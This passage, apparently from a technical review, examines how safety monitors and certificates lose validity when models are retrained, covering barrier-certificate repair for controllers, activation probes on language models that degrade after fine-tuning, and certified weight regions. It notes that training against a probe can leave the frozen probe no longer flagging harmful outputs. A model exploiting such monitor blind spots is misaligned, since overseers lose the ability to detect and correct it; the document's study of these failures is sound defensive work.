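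Take the vehicle approaching a wall, with h as the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance at 5 m/s². At 10 m/s and 10 metres from the wall, h is zero. The original controller brakes at 5 m/s², and after 0.1 seconds h is still zero. Suppose engineers retrain the controller for a smoother ride and it now brakes at 4 m/s² in that state:

distance left = 10 − (10 × 0.1 − ½ × 4 × 0.1²) = 9.02 m

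stopping distance from 9.6 m/s = 9.6² / (2 × 5) = 9.22 m

h = 9.02 − 9.22 = −0.20 m

The condition fails, so the proof does not apply. If the vehicle kept braking at 4 m/s², it would hit the wall at about 4.5 m/s.

The new controller may still be safe even though the proof is void. If it always starts braking 20 metres from the wall, the vehicle never reaches the state where the condition fails, and a different barrier function might prove the controller safe. Until someone finds such a function, the controller's safety remains unproven.

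### Finding violations and repairing the certificate

Checking the condition everywhere requires the equation f. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) considers machines that engineers can run but have no equations for. Its monitor flags a state if the machine has become unsafe or if the certificate breaks one of its conditions there. The flagged states become training data for both the controller and the certificate. Another version of the monitor estimates how soon a violation could happen and gives a warning beforehand.

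They tested this on a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 others. The original controller kept the drone out of unsafe states 93.99% of the time. After monitoring 1,000 flights, they retrained both networks on the flagged states, which raised the figure to 99.13%. In a two-minute flight, that cuts the unsafe time from about seven seconds to one. Retraining with a simpler monitor, which ignored the certificate and flagged only unsafe states, raised the figure to 96.61%, although that monitor collected more examples (878 against 548). States that break the certificate's conditions seem to be more useful for training, probably because many of them occur before the drone becomes unsafe.

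The repaired certificate was still not a proof, because a proof needs the condition on how h changes to hold everywhere. The condition held 45.38% of the time before the repair and at most 91.67% afterwards. Yu and colleagues offer no guarantee and accept that a repaired controller could be worse than the original, though they never saw this happen. They recommend the method for controllers that are already safe at least 90% of the time. In another test, they started with a ship's controller that was almost always safe but had a poor certificate. They retrained only the certificate, and violations fell sharply.

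Engineers who have the equations can restore a real proof. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, studied certificates that fail because a new obstacle appears after deployment. They draw a box around the obstacle and keep the old controller and certificate outside it. Inside the box, they first recalculate only the last layer of the certificate's network, the repair that needs the least computation. If that fails, they adjust the controller as well, and as a last resort they retrain both networks for the box alone. They then check that the proof still holds when the machine crosses the edge of the box.

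They added five obstacles, one after another, to each of four small simulated control tasks, and compared local repair with retraining the whole controller and certificate. These are the times in seconds for the first three obstacles, with a two-hour limit on full retraining:

| Task | Local repair, 1st obstacle | 2nd | 3rd | Full retraining, 1st obstacle | 2nd and 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
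| B1 | 67.9 | 13.5 | 14.3 | 1,516.3 | timed out |
| B2 | 50.1 | 54.4 | 10.9 | 1,309.5 | timed out |
| Mountain car | 321.6 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 1,114.0 | timed out |
| Pendulum | 932.3 | 82.9 | 86.3 | timed out | timed out |

Local repair succeeded for every obstacle, while full retraining succeeded only for the first obstacle on three of the tasks. In those three cases local repair was on average 17.3 times faster, with individual figures ranging from about 3.5 to 26. After five obstacles the repaired controllers earned 16.2% less reward than the originals. On the mountain car task, a box at 60% of the default size led to failure, and one at 140% increased the local retraining time from 11.9 seconds to 402.5 seconds.

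Lv and colleagues also compared their local repair method with a shield, which overrides dangerous actions as the machine runs, much like the Simplex switch. Over 200 runs of B1 with three obstacles, the shield intervened 1,354 times, took 573.2 seconds of computing and succeeded in 97% of runs. Local repair took 95.7 seconds and succeeded in every run. However, retraining the controller would invalidate the repaired certificate but not the shield.

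Local repair is fast because the old controller still acts outside the repaired region, so the old proof still holds there. Ordinary retraining can change the controller's action in any state, so engineers can't safely reuse the proof in any region. To repair a certificate locally after retraining, they would have to confine the new controller to one region and use the old one everywhere else.

It is hard to tell that a certificate has failed when the machine is subject to random disturbances, because one bad step proves little. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, use a barrier value B that is at least 1 in unsafe states and must not rise on average. Their monitor, which needs no equations for the machine, starts each run with a score of 1 and multiplies it at every step by 1 + λδ, where δ is the latest change in B and λ is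 a weight set before that step. If the certificate is valid, the score cannot grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 during a run is at most 5%. A score of 20 is therefore good evidence that the certificate no longer fits.

A robot arm with deliberately introduced faults left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 runs. When the team used a more sensitive alarm setting and stopped the arm when the alarm went off, it left in 19. In some of those runs, it left within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up to trigger the alarm. The alarm also tests the controller, the certificate and the machine together, so after a retraining it can show that the combination no longer works, but not what has changed or which part to fix.

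### Probes that read a language model's activations

Developers of language models use probes to detect content such as harmful requests and personal information. A linear probe takes the activations at one layer, a list x of a few thousand numbers, and calculates a score w·x + b. If the score is above a threshold, the probe flags the input. Developers train the weights w and the offset b on a few hundred labelled examples. Probes need little extra computation because the model already computes the activations.

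The weights w are meaningful only for the activations of the model they were fitted to. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data, can rotate the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts, so the probe ranks them less accurately. It can also shift all the scores together. Suppose harmful prompts score 2 on average, harmless ones score −2, and the threshold is 0. If an update lowers every score by 3, the averages become −1 and −5. The ranking and the AUROC do not change, but most harmful prompts now fall below the threshold.

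Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, froze them, and tested them again after 12 kinds of update, making 2,520 comparisons across different layers and training samples. Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory, did little harm. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of cases, and no probe fell below 0.70, the level under which Duan counted a probe as unusable. Fine-tuning with small add-on sets of weights caused a drop of 0.05 or more in 43% of cases, or 54% when the underlying model was also quantized. About one probe in seven became unusable.

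The damage depended heavily on what the probe was meant to detect. These figures cover all the updates, including quantization:

| Probe for | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | Unusable | Median change in share caught, at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 57.1% | 28.4% | −6.7 points |
| Harmful requests | 35.9% | 4.3% | −10.0 points |
| High-stakes situations | 21.0% | 4.0% | −11.7 points |
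| Requests a model should refuse | 7.9% | 0% | −3.3 points |

The last column matters most to an operator who can tolerate few false alarms. The median AUROC of the high-stakes probes fell by only 0.014, but the share of target cases they caught at a strict threshold fell by 11.7 percentage points.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, reached a more reassuring result. He trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a model trained on reasoning written by a stronger model. The direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a separate set of prompts. Tsatsos reports that Shrivastava and Holtzman found in 2025 that probes trained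 on base models often work on the chat versions.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Tsatsos may have tested one of the more durable kinds of probe. He trained his probes on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that share alarming words. Duan used XSTest for the probe that detects requests a model should refuse, and that probe held up best. The successor models Tsatsos tested had also changed a great deal, so the size of an update is a poor guide to whether a probe will still work afterward.

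Even in his study, the threshold did not carry over well. At the default setting, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the models trained on reasoning. AUROC barely changed, so the scores had probably shifted upwards together. As with the Perth bed forecasts, AUROC alone would have barely revealed the problem.

A probe's accuracy can also depend on which position in the text it reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared base models with further-trained versions and found that probes transferred only partially at the last position before the answer. In four of six model families, even probes trained on the new version were less accurate at that position than the base model's probes had been, on at least one set of texts. Further training had made the information harder to find in these models.

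All of these probes detect something about the text, which stays the same whichever model processes it. Probes that predict the model's own behaviour have a further problem, because that behaviour can change. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) moved probes between six models by mapping one model's activations to another's. For properties of the prompt, such as whether it was harmful, the probes kept 94% to 99.5% of their above-chance AUROC. They did worse at predicting sycophancy, which is changing an answer to match the user's opinion. AUROC for sycophancy fell from 0.82 to 0.62 for one type of probe and from 0.78 to 0.71 for another.

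The loss arose partly because the models were sycophantic on different prompts. On prompts in which the user pushed for a different answer, Alpman and Altun found that this disagreement explained almost all of the loss for the sturdier type of probe. No conversion of the activations can correct for this disagreement. Two versions of one model would probably disagree less than these models, which came from different families, but the same mechanism lowered the catch rate in the arithmetic example.

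### Choosing a remedy

After an update, a team can revalidate the monitor by testing it on the new version. If the monitor is meant to catch the model's errors, this takes a lot of labeling, because its catch rate can only be measured on cases the model gets wrong. Measuring a catch rate of about 90% to within five percentage points requires roughly 140 errors. If the model errs on 2% of cases, the team has to label about 7,000 cases to find that many. At an error rate of 1%, it has to label about 14,000, so revalidation takes more labeling as the model improves.

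Teams with many probes can use a predictor to decide which to test first, though it cannot replace the tests. Duan trained one to predict which probes an update would damage, using only information available before anyone tested the updated model. When only 30% of the probes could be rechecked, choosing them with the predictor caught up to 38 percentage points more of the failures than choosing them with a simpler lookup or at random.

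If the scores have shifted but the ranking is still good, recalibrating the threshold may be enough, but the team needs harmless inputs from the monitor's real setting. Alpman and Altun set a threshold for 5% false alarms on one collection of harmless prompts and got 31% on another. When they used prompts of the right kind, the rate came out near 5%. Even a useless monitor would reach that rate, because the method sets the threshold by counting false alarms. With the false alarm rate set at 5%, one type of transferred probe caught 81.1% of unsafe prompts and another caught 50.7%. A team that recalibrates a monitor therefore has to measure its catch rate again.

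When the ranking itself has worsened, the team can realign the activations. It runs the same unlabelled prompts through both versions of the model, calculates a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the result. This worked for all 111 damaged probes on which Duan tried it, where success meant recovering half of the lost AUROC or getting back above 0.70. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also restored probes in all nine cases it tried, and concluded that anyone monitoring a model that is still training needs an explicit recalibration procedure.

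It's less clear what kind of map to use. In those nine cases, a pure rotation recovered only about half of what the probes had lost. But Alpman and Altun found that rotations worked better than more flexible maps between different models, even though the flexible maps fitted the activations better. A close fit on ordinary text therefore doesn't guarantee that the probe will work, so the team still needs some labelled examples to check it.

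Probes can also use features that are more stable than raw activations. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each input by how similar its activations are to those of a few hundred fixed examples. Probes built this way lost less performance after updates than standard ones, but some failed to transfer even when the new model still contained the relevant information.

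Retraining the monitor is often the simplest fix. In Duan's tests, new probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so those models still held the information. If the probe detects a property of the prompt, the old labels are still correct, and the team only has to run the old prompts through the new model. If the probe predicts the model's behaviour, the team has to label the new model's behaviour from scratch.

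The team can also constrain the update so that the monitor doesn't go out of date. Lv and colleagues did this by keeping the old controller outside the box. *Safety Anchor* (2026) found that limiting how far a language model's activations can move is not enough, because a model can become harmful while its activations move less than they do in harmless training. The effect of a change can depend more on where it occurs than on its size.

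*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that if developers use a probe's score as a training signal, the frozen probe can stop flagging harmful outputs even though a new probe could still detect them.

### Retraining the model and its monitor on the same data

Retraining the model and monitor together can hide the errors the monitor misses. In the arithmetic example, the new version makes 1,000 errors and the monitor catches 600. If people review only the flagged cases and the log records everything else as correct, the 400 missed errors enter the training data as correct answers. Retraining then teaches the model to repeat those errors and the monitor to ignore them. If the team tests the monitor on the same log, it will measure a catch rate of 100% instead of the true 60%, because the only errors identified in the log are the 600 the monitor caught.

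The number of alarms can fall without the system becoming safer. In one of Cao and colleagues' simulated systems, 47.27% of runs raised an alarm although none became unsafe. When the team retrained only the certificate, the alarms stopped and the system behaved just as it had before. The alarms had been unnecessary in this case, but an operator who saw only the alarm count could not have told whether the controller had become safer.

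In another system, they retrained the controller and the certificate together. Alarms fell from 46.69% of runs to none, and unsafe runs fell from 42.88% to 0.04%. Safety improved, but the remaining unsafe runs, about 400 in a million, all occurred without an alarm. The team could count them because the simulator recorded every exit from the safe region, whether or not the monitor raised an alarm. For their drone, Yu and colleagues trained both networks on states that the monitor had flagged, but they too could measure unsafe time directly.

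A hospital or a language-model developer has no such simulator. Its most direct way to get independent evidence is to have people review a random sample of the cases the monitor did not flag, and to keep that sample out of the training data for both the model and the monitor. With the figures above, 5,000 unflagged cases would contain about 20 missed errors from the new version, compared with about 5 from the old one. The reviewers also need a source of correct answers other than the log, because missed errors look like successes there.

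## Certified limits on how far the weights may move

Engineers can't test every set of weights that retraining might produce, but for some networks they can calculate a minimum accuracy that holds for every set in a region. As long as retraining keeps the weights inside that region, the original evidence still applies. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general method for finding such regions and keeping updates inside them.

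A simple cap on how far the weights move does not guarantee that a model stays safe. *Safety Anchor* describes a test in which a language model was trained on harmful examples under a strict limit on weight distance. Its harmful outputs surged between training steps 60 and 600, while the distance stayed about the same. A small step in one direction can do more damage than a large step in another, so the limits have to be calculated from how the model behaves as its weights move in each direction.

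### What counts as a safe update

Let θ be the list of the model's weights, and let φ(θ, x, y) be a penalty for the model's output on input x when the correct answer is y. In the simplest case φ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. The specification is a limit δ on that average, such as 10%. An update mechanism M is any procedure that takes the current weights and a new dataset D′ and returns a change to the weights. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call it δ-safe if

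E[φ(θ + M(θ, D′), x, y)] ≤ δ for every possible dataset D′,

where the average E is over the data of the original task.

This is a strong condition because it must hold for every possible dataset. Even if the new data are mislabelled or chosen by an attacker, the updated model must keep its error rate on the original task below 10%. However, the definition sets no requirement for performance on the new task, so a mechanism that never changes the weights is δ-safe as long as the original model met the limit. The difficulty is to allow as much change as possible while remaining δ-safe.

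For this they define a locally invariant domain, a connected region T of weight settings that contains the current weights θ and in which every point meets the specification:

E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T.

If training produces weights outside T, the system projects them onto T, replacing them with the nearest point in T. Any training method followed by this projection is δ-safe, so nobody has to analyse the training method itself.

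### A region for two weights

Suppose a model with two weights outputs f = w1 + 2·w2 on some input, and the specification is f ≥ 1.5. Both weights are currently 1, so f is 3. If each weight may range from 0.5 to 1.5, the allowed weights form a box. Raising either weight raises f, so f is lowest at the corner where both weights are 0.5, which gives f = 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5. Checking this one corner therefore proves that every point in the box meets the specification.

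Suppose retraining proposes the weights (0.2, 1.4). The first weight is outside the box, so projection raises it to 0.5, giving (0.5, 1.4). But the proposed weights already produced an output of 0.2 + 2 × 1.4 = 3.0, twice what the specification requires. The method is conservative because it checks only whether the weights are in the box, and many safe weights are outside it.

The shape of the box matters as well as its size. The largest box centred on (1, 1) that keeps the lowest output at 1.5 lets w1 range from 0.25 to 1.75 and w2 from 0.625 to 1.375. Its area is 1.125 instead of 1, and it gives more room to w1, which affects the output less. But if the new task requires w2 to fall to 0.5, only the smaller box allows it.

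### Interval bounds for a whole network

In a network with several layers, the worst corner is no longer obvious. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use interval bound propagation, which carries ranges through the network in place of single numbers:

1. Each weight has a lowest and highest value, given by the box.
2. For a given input, the method multiplies and adds these ranges to find the lowest and highest value of every unit in the first layer.
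3. It applies the activation function to both ends of each range. This works for functions that never decrease, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.
4. It repeats this for each layer until every possible answer has a range of scores.
5. It then compares the lowest score of the correct answer with the highest score of every other answer.

If the correct answer still scores highest in the worst case, every model in the box gets that test case right. The share of test cases that pass this check is a certified minimum for every model's accuracy on the full set of test cases. The check takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network normally.

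The certified minimum can be far too pessimistic. Suppose a unit's value h ranges from 0.5 to 1.5, the correct answer scores 2h and the wrong answer scores h. The correct answer always scores higher. But the method treats the two scores as independent, even though both depend on the same h. It computes a range of 1 to 3 for the correct answer and 0.5 to 1.5 for the wrong one, and fails to certify the case because 1 is less than 1.5. The bounds get looser with each layer, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that in a deep network the early layers can end up almost frozen, with most of the remaining room to change in the last ones.

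The method also assumes the worst weights for each case separately. Suppose the model misclassifies one patient only when a certain weight is above 1.4 and another only when that weight is below 0.6. No single value of the weight causes both errors, but the certified error rate counts both.

### Searching for a useful region

To find a large box, the team maximises

(size of the box) + λ × (δ − certified error).

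The number λ sets the penalty for breaking the limit. It rises while the certified error is above δ, which favors a smaller box, and falls when the error is below δ. Gradient methods can't work directly with accuracy because it changes in jumps, so the search uses the average probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The final certificate uses actual accuracy.

In a test with two tasks, the best performance on the second task came from boxes found early in the search, rather than from the largest box. Later, the search mostly gave more room to weights that barely affected the output and held the weights needed for the second task nearly fixed. The team therefore saves several boxes during the search. When an update arrives, the system can project it into the closest box or the one that gives the best results on the new data.

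Knowing roughly what the model will have to learn next helps a great deal. In one test on handwritten digits, an ordinary box left the model with only 20% accuracy on the second task. Using a small sample of that task's data to identify the weights the model would need, and freezing the other 82.5%, raised accuracy to 73%. Without such a sample, the best result was about 39%, with large differences between runs. A hospital that retrains in March could use February's visits as its sample, but a manufacturer that certifies a box at launch would have to guess what the model will need to learn.

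### Protecting several tasks at once

Suppose the two-weight model, now at (0.5, 1.4), learns a second task that requires w2 − w1 ≥ 0.3. A box with w1 from 0.2 to 0.8 and w2 from 1.1 to 1.7 is safe for this task, because its worst corner gives 1.1 − 0.8 = 0.3. To protect both tasks, the next update has to stay where the two boxes overlap, with w1 from 0.5 to 0.8 and w2 from 1.1 to 1.5. This shrinks the safe area from 1 to 0.12. The current weights are always in the overlap, so the model can always be left unchanged, but the overlap can become too small for the model to learn a new task.

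The same technique can protect groups of patients. The hypothetical emergency department requires 75% accuracy both for patients with blood tests and for those without. It could calculate one region for each group and keep the weights within the overlap. A single region based on average accuracy would allow the same failure that occurred with the March candidate.

If the developer has kept some of the old data, it can also calculate a new box around the current weights using data from all the tasks, so that a model at the edge of its old box has room to move again.

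### From a sample to a guarantee

The specification is about the average over all cases, but engineers only have a sample. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues correct for this with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one. With N independent cases and confidence 1 − β, the certified error on the sample must be at most

δ − √(ln(1/β) / (2N)).

For 10,000 cases, 95% confidence and a 10% limit, the correction is √(ln 20 / 20,000) = 0.0122, so the certified error on the sample must be at most about 8.8%. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, and an exact binomial test, which uses the fact that each case either passes or fails, would allow up to about 9.5%.

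Small groups are much harder to certify. With 200 cases, the Hoeffding correction is 8.7 percentage points. The emergency department had 200 untested patients in its sample and requires 75% accuracy for them, so it would need a certified accuracy of 83.7% on the sample. The current version gets 80% of them right. The hospital therefore couldn't certify even a region containing only the current weights.

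One sample can cover every future model in the box because the interval method assumes the worst weights in the box for each sampled case. No model in the box can have a higher average error than the average of these worst cases. An ordinary release gate has to compare each new version with the last, and the risk of a wrong approval grows with each comparison.

This argument holds only if the team chose the region without looking at the sample. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call for an evaluation set held out from training, but their published algorithm uses the same dataset to train the model and to choose the region. The search adjusts the limits on every weight until the certified error on that dataset is acceptable, so the error can be lower on those cases than on new ones. The region may well be safe, but the formula no longer justifies the 95% confidence.

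In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) simulated 100 candidate models, each slightly worse than the tolerance allowed, and tested them all on the same data. When they released any candidate that passed, without correcting for the number of attempts, a harmful one got through in 97.5% of trials. With a correction, this happened in 3.0% of trials.

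A team can avoid the problem by searching for boxes on one part of the data and certifying them on another. If it saves 100 boxes and certifies them all on 10,000 fresh cases, it can divide the 5% risk of error among the boxes, and the limit on the sample falls only from 8.8% to about 8.1%. It should also divide the risk across a series of tasks, because five guarantees with 95% confidence each may give only 75% confidence that all five hold.

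### Digits, photographs and text

The first experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The team divided the ten digits into five pairs, and a small network learned the pairs one after another. In the easiest version, the network was given the pair each digit came from. In another, it had to classify digits as odd or even, and in the hardest, it had to identify any digit from the pairs learned so far.

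The comparison methods included plain retraining and two methods that reduce forgetting but give no guarantee. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, and Learning without Forgetting (LwF) trains the new model to imitate the old one's outputs. All the methods designed to reduce forgetting did well in the easiest version, but average accuracy fell in the other two as tasks accumulated. The certified method was competitive with the others, and in the odd-even version it retained more accuracy on the first pair. In the hardest version, with up to 15,000 stored examples, it also beat A-GEM, which learns from stored data.

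Certification made training slower but still practical. Learning two tasks took 43 seconds on average, including 13 to find the box, compared with 16 seconds for plain retraining.

The second experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The team trained a whole image network, ResNet18, on the first task and then fine-tuned only its final layer. The certified method was more accurate than the baselines at telling animals from vehicles. However, its certified minimum accuracy was lower than the accuracy the baselines reached without a guarantee, so an engineer relying on the certificate would have had to plan for a worse model than any in the comparison.

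The language experiments changed even less of the model. Frozen embedding models from five companies converted each text into a list of numbers, and retraining changed only the linear layer that classified those numbers. The team first trained this layer to detect hate speech in Jigsaw, a collection of online comments, and then updated it on each of five other collections. The specification was a minimum balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for hateful and harmless comments) on Jigsaw. The certificates often guaranteed that the classifier would keep much of its original accuracy.

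The constraint sometimes slightly reduced accuracy on the new data, and some classifiers matched or beat the baseline. But the baseline used only one of the five embedding models, M2-BERT, so a constrained classifier built on a better embedding model could beat it even if the constraint had done real harm to accuracy. A second set of tests, in which a classifier of positive and negative sentiment moved from English to other languages, had similar results and the same weakness, because its baseline used EWC with a single embedding model, Voyage-3.

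A single linear layer is the easiest case for interval bounds because the ranges have no later layers in which to grow, so the calculated worst case for each text is exact. The team argues that the framework can accommodate arbitrarily large models, but these tests don't show that it can find a useful region for all the weights of a language model. The tests also covered only classification, where a program can easily check whether an answer is right.

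### Whether a monitor stays valid inside the region

When a region is certified for accuracy, the certificate covers only accuracy. Two versions of a model can both meet a 10% limit while making different mistakes, so a monitor fitted to the old version's errors can still go out of date.

The definition leaves φ open, so a team could include the monitor in the specification by setting φ to 1 only when the model is wrong and the monitor does not flag the case. If the monitor uses only the inputs, as a rule about missing measurements does, the interval method can certify this limit too, though Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested only accuracy. Probes that read frozen embeddings, like those in the language experiments, would receive the same activations after an update. This keeps a probe for harmful content valid, but it does not help one that predicts the classifier's mistakes.

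### InterContiNet and its successors

The idea of keeping weights within certified intervals is older. Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, introduced InterContiNet, which gives each task a box inside the previous task's box. It first trains the weights at the centre. It then starts with the widest intervals that fit inside the old box and shrinks them until a chosen share of the model's accuracy is certified. These are its average accuracies, in percent, after learning all five pairs of MNIST digits:

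| Method | Knows which pair | Doesn't know, two classes | Doesn't know, ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retraining | 96.3 | 64.6 | 19.0 |
| EWC | 97.0 | 76.9 | 18.9 |
| LwF | 97.0 | 82.8 | 49.4 |
| InterContiNet | 98.9 | 77.8 | 40.7 |
| Training on all the data at once | 99.7 | 99.0 | 98.5 |

In a test on images of clothing, the model reached 95.3% accuracy on its first task. With the setting at 95%, InterContiNet guaranteed that accuracy on this task would never fall below about 90.5%, which is 95% of the original figure. With the setting at 5%, the guaranteed minimum was less than 5% accuracy, which left more room to learn later tasks, but the observed accuracy still stayed above 90% throughout training. Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that they calculated the guarantees on the training data. They also had to leave out batch normalization, a common component of image networks,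 because it uses running statistics that they couldn't predict.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search for the largest useful box, whereas InterContiNet accepts any box that meets its threshold. In their tests, InterContiNet's intervals tended to collapse, and a two-task run took 70 seconds with InterContiNet and 43 with their own method. A later variant, *HINT* (2024), uses a second network to generate the intervals. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues left HINT out of their comparison because it places no hard limits on the second network's weights, so its guarantee is not strictly sound.

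In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) applied certified regions to reinforcement learning. They assume engineers can list every situation in which some action is dangerous and identify the safe actions in each. The model picks the action it gives the highest probability. If three of four actions are safe, the method requires their combined probability to stay above 75% everywhere in the box. At least one safe action then has a probability above 25%, while the dangerous action's probability is below 25%, so the model never picks it.

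They tested this in Frozen Lake, a small grid world in which an agent has to reach a goal without falling into holes. After learning one lake, the agent trained on a second with the holes in different places. The first three columns show how it then did on the first lake:

| Method | Dangerous squares handled safely | Safe runs | Reward | Reward on second lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted retraining | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
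| EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The proof guaranteed safety but not performance. In a second game, where the agent collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones, SafeAdapt's reward on the old task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as with unrestricted retraining. Because the guarantee covers every dangerous situation, it needs no statistical correction, but it works only where engineers can list all those situations. Anisimov and colleagues tested grids of up to 8 by 8 squares.

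*Human-Centered Learning Mechanics* (2026) instead certifies each step separately. It calculates an upper limit on the risk after a step from the current risk, its slope in the direction of the step, and a bound on how sharply that slope can change. If the current risk is at most 8%, the slope adds at most 1.5 percentage points, and the change in slope adds at most 0.3, then the new risk is at most 9.8%, so the step passes a 10% limit. This method avoids confining the weights to a fixed box, but it needs valid estimates of the risk and its slope at every step.

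*In-Cell Learning* (2026) comes closer to updating a full language model, but its guarantee is different. It describes language models whose weights keep changing within a set that leaves the released 4-bit file unchanged. The file is kept fixed because benchmark reports, safety reviews and sign-offs all refer to it. The paper proves that training can't move the weights out of this set, but measurements are needed to tell whether the model still behaves as it did in those reviews.

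### When the old data no longer describe the world

These accuracy guarantees all concern the original task's data, but models are often retrained because their data has drifted. Such guarantees can then be of little use. At the Perth children's hospital, any guarantee about the locked model's accuracy on the 2019 data would still have been true in 2024, when the model's bed forecasts had become badly inaccurate.

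Covariate shift can break a limit even if the model performs as well as before on every kind of patient. Suppose the certified error is 5% for younger patients and 30% for elderly ones. If 20% of patients are elderly, the average is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. If the share of elderly patients rises to 40%, the average becomes 15%. A hospital that knows the new shares can recalculate the average without collecting new outcomes, but it can't do this for every shift. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) proves, for a related certification problem, that a limit on how much more common any kind of case can become is not enough by itself. Its practical method needs a list of possible shifts fixed in advance.

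Concept drift is worse, because the guarantee can then prevent the model from learning the right answer. Suppose the hospital changes its admission policy, and the correct prediction flips for 15% of patients. A model that followed the new policy perfectly would be wrong on 15% of patients by the old labels, so a 10% limit rules it out. Every model is wrong on each of those patients under one policy or the other, so its two error rates add up to at least 15%. Capping the error under the old policy at 10% therefore leaves an error of at least 5% under the new one, however much new data the hospital collects.

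The guarantee is most useful when the old cases will recur or are still occurring. For example, heatstroke returns every summer, and a classifier that learns Spanish still has English users. The danger in these situations is catastrophic forgetting, which the method addresses directly. If the old labels have become wrong, the team has to drop that guarantee and certify a new region on recent cases.

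The interval calculation can run on any input. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) uses it on individual test cases to bound how much the loss could differ between any two models in a region. An operator could run it on today's patients to find those whose predictions a future update might change. The operator would still need those patients' outcomes to know which prediction was right.

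Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, test updates on current data without needing outcomes. Before training, the developer declares which inputs an update is meant to affect, then runs the old and new versions side by side on real traffic. Every changed decision outside the declared scope counts as leakage. In ordinary updates that adapted language models to a new subject or policy with small add-on sets of weights, only about 7% to 36% of the changed decisions were within the declared scope. Penalizing the distance the weights moved didn't solve the leakage problem.

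Usama and Qadir succeeded by training the new version to match the old one's decisions on unlabelled prompts outside the scope. They could then certify leakage of at most 5% with a few hundred to a few thousand inputs. Their experiments included models with up to 72 billion parameters, but the certificates cover only decisions such as multiple-choice answers. In open-ended chat, processing the same prompts in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of an unchanged model's responses, and no update passed.

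Unlike a certified region, this test gives evidence about today's inputs, but it uses the old version's decisions as the reference. Many of those decisions are wrong after a change in admission policy. Correcting them counts as leakage unless the hospital declared in advance which patients the new policy would affect. Checking whether the new decisions are better still requires data from recent patients with known outcomes.

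## Approval tests for a long series of updates

When a hospital's patients or admission policy change, retraining may have to move the model's weights outside their certified region. The hospital then depends on testing each candidate model before release. Testing one candidate is routine statistics, but testing a series of 50 is harder because the small losses each test allows can add up, and the chance that at least one test gives a wrong result can grow.

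In *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) studied both problems for medical software that a company may update automatically under a plan agreed with the regulator in advance. They took the term "bio-creep" from drug trials, where a series of successful trials can end with a drug much worse than the first if each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the one before. They consider the risk greater for software because it is quicker and easier to change than a drug.

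### How permitted losses add up

Feng and colleagues score each model on several measures. For a model that sorts patients into ill and well, the usual two are sensitivity, the share of ill patients it flags, and specificity, the share of well patients it leaves unflagged. Let m_k(f) be the score of model f on measure k, and let ε_k be the non-inferiority margin for that measure. A candidate f′ is an acceptable update to f if

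- m_k(f′) ≥ m_k(f) − ε_k for every measure k, and
- m_k(f′) > m_k(f) for at least one measure.

The second condition rules out updates that improve nothing. Companies have sometimes changed medical products just to extend a patent or to make the products harder for competitors to match.

Suppose the margin is 0.05 for both measures and the first version scores 0.80 on each. Every update loses 0.025 on one measure and gains 0.0125 on the other, alternating between the two:

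| Updates so far | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8000 | 0.8000 |
| 1 | 0.7750 | 0.8125 |
| 2 | 0.7875 | 0.7875 |
| 3 | 0.7625 | 0.8000 |
| 4 | 0.7750 | 0.7750 |
| 20 | 0.6750 | 0.6750 |

Each update is acceptable compared with its predecessor, because one measure falls by only half the margin and the other improves. But every two updates lower both measures by a net 0.0125, so 20 updates lower them by 0.125. Over the series, the number of ill patients missed rises from 200 to 325 per 1,000.

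Comparing each candidate with the first version would have stopped this at the second update, when both measures were below 0.80 and neither had improved. The margin alone would have stopped it only at the seventh update, when sensitivity was 0.0625 below its starting value.

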